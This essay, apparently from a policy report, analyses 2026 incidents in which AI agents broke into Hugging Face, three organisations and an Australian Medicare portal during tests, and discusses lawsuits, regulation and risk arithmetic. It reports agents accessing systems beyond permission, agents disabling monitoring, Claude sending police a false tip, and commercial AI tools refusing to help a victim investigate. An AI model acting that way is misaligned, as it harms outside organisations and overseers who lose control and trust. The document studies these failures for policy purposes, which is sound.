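The attack on Hugging Face took place while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) describes a complaint that blames OpenAI for running the tests without its usual filters against hacking. A developer does have a reason to turn off such filters when it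 wants to know the most a model can do, but isolation and monitoring then matter more, and in this case both failed.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Delangue later said talks were going well. He also said his company had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest developers, according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A developer may therefore avoid paying for harm even when the victim knows who caused it.

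California's lawsuit might make OpenAI pay more. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the state's complaint as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earned in less than three minutes at its August rate. A court could count more violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. That could cost the company far more.

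OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, and it found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments. Anthropic admitted that it could have done more to review its records.

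In mid-June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, without permission. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the statistics were totals without personal information. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day.

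OpenAI apologised but is not expected to face any penalty, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The agent had broken no existing law, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Notification was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

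The government now plans to require companies to report incidents promptly and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It is also considering a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Companies that report in time would probably get some protection from penalties, which would reduce the risk of being honest. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents still wouldn't know what to report.

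### When the least careful firm matters most

Some protection depends almost entirely on the least careful firm. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers set up fake copies of its website and stole shoppers' money and card details. Security experts told reporters that AI tools can now copy a website in minutes. If 19 of 20 firms stopped their tools from copying shops' websites, scammers would use the twentieth firm's tool, and the other firms' restrictions would protect hardly anyone. The same is true of help with making a biological weapon, provided the least careful firm's model is capable enough to give it.

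Everyday errors work differently because nobody is searching for the weakest safeguard. If 19 accountants check a chatbot's tax advice and one doesn't, the harm is mostly limited to that one accountant's clients.

Accidents that could harm the public fall between these two cases, since every firm adds some risk but a careless firm adds much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 firms each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is

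1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

If one firm becomes careless and its chance rises to 20%, the result is

1 − 0.99^19 × 0.80 = 34%.

If the other 19 firms then eliminated their own risk completely, the chance would drop only to 20%. Bringing the careless firm back to 1% would reduce it slightly more, to 18%. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore look for the careless firm first.

Outsiders may struggle to find evidence of how safe a model is. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models from 2025 had published results on nine common tests of properties such as fairness and resistance to misuse. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. The other developers may well have run private tests, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to compare developers.

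The calculation assumes that the firms' incidents are independent, so an incident at one firm doesn't change the chance of an incident at another. Shared models can break this assumption, as they do for insurers, and so can shared infrastructure, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). In the extreme case, all 20 firms use one model, and a fault with a 1% yearly chance would hit every firm at once. The chance of at least one incident in a year would then be 1% instead of 18%, but a year with the fault would have 20 incidents. The average is 0.2 incidents a year in both cases. The shared fault is probably worse for society, because hospitals and banks that could cope with one failure may not be able to cope with 20 at once.

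One firm's incident can also make other firms safer if the firm discloses it. Anthropic might not have found its own breaches or improved its tests if OpenAI had kept the Hugging Face incident private.

### Failures at the best-scoring developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for three of the four cases, yet they came first and second in both the Future of Life Institute's index and the scores for the White House commitments. Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October. In one, its model Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. If the companies with the most safety practices keep having accidents, wider adoption of those practices may not protect the public.

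This is probably partly because these companies look harder for problems and disclose more of them. A developer that never reviewed its old tests would have had nothing to announce, so a lack of known incidents at Mistral or DeepSeek is weak evidence that they are safe. A careless firm with a weaker model may also cause less harm because its agents can't break into many systems.

But disclosure and capability don't explain everything. The attack on Hugging Face and the three breaches at Anthropic happened during safety tests, one of the practices that the argument is meant to promote. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous if the developer does not isolate and monitor the model. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. Counting a company's safety practices can hide this problem, because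 a company that takes nine precautions may still cause an accident by omitting a tenth.

A practice can also fail after a company adopts it. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. The state blames a culture that puts growth before safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major developer has found the same problem. Both could be right, since competition in the race models pushes every developer to take too little care, and the technical problem may be hard even for a careful one.

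The cases therefore weaken the claim that adopting more safety practices is enough, but they support the claim that missing practices cause harm. There is also slight evidence that adding the right practice helps. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian parliament that this had allowed the company to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken 30 days to report the Medicare intrusion after discovering it. This is a single comparison based on the company's own account, and political pressure may also have sped up the second report.

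### Small firms and the reach of a failure

The 20-firm example treats all serious incidents as equally harmful, but a failure at a large developer can reach far more people. Suppose a large developer has 100 million users, a small one has 100,000, and an incident at either would harm a tenth of its users. If the large developer has a 1% chance of an incident each year, it would harm an average of 100,000 people a year. If the small developer has a 20% chance, it would harm an average of 2,000. The large developer would do 50 times as much harm on average, even though it is one-twentieth as likely to have an incident.

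A rule that exempts small firms may therefore leave out little of the total risk to firms' own users. The exemption is less reassuring when the harm reaches other people. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's health portal, which could affect Australians whether or not they had a ChatGPT account. A small developer's agent could do the same if it were capable enough.

None of the three developers in these cases is small. The closest example of a small firm is Irregular, a specialist contractor whose misunderstanding with Anthropic contributed to the breaches. That case also shows that a large developer's safety can depend on a smaller supplier. The shortage of cases at small firms is only weak evidence that they are safer, because journalists are less likely to notice their failures.

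### Public defences and recovery

A developer's mistake harms society less if the potential victims can defend themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, however, commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. In this case, the safety practice of refusing dangerous requests obstructed the victim. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and help contain the breach. The model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, scored a third as much as Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index.

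By contrast, the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI. Defenders also have less time to fix weaknesses. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected software weakness in about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years. But defenders can use AI too. In October, security researchers used it to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites offline to repair them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

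The potential victims usually pay for such defences. If a developer saves $4 million by skipping a precaution and 1,000 outside organisations each spend $10,000 to protect themselves, society is $6 million worse off even if no attack succeeds. Granting Delangue's request for computing power would have moved some of the cost of defence back to the developer.

The three hacking cases did limited damage. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the Medicare intrusion minor, but warned that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious. British Columbia's allegation against OpenAI is far graver. The province has sued the company over a mass shooting at a school, claiming that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If a court agrees, OpenAI's failure to report will have contributed to the deaths of people who had no dealings with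 the company.

Even deaths on that scale would not prove that society as a whole is vulnerable. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step does not establish the rest. For a catastrophe to happen, an initial failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and recovery has to fail. The cases of 2026 are good evidence that developers' own barriers can fail and that outsiders may not notice for months. But Hugging Face contained the attack, and Australia's health system kept working.

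These victims were also better able to respond than many others would be. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and could run a capable model on its own computers. A hospital with 200 staff would probably have no AI specialists and no way to run such a model, and it could not close for a week while somebody investigated.
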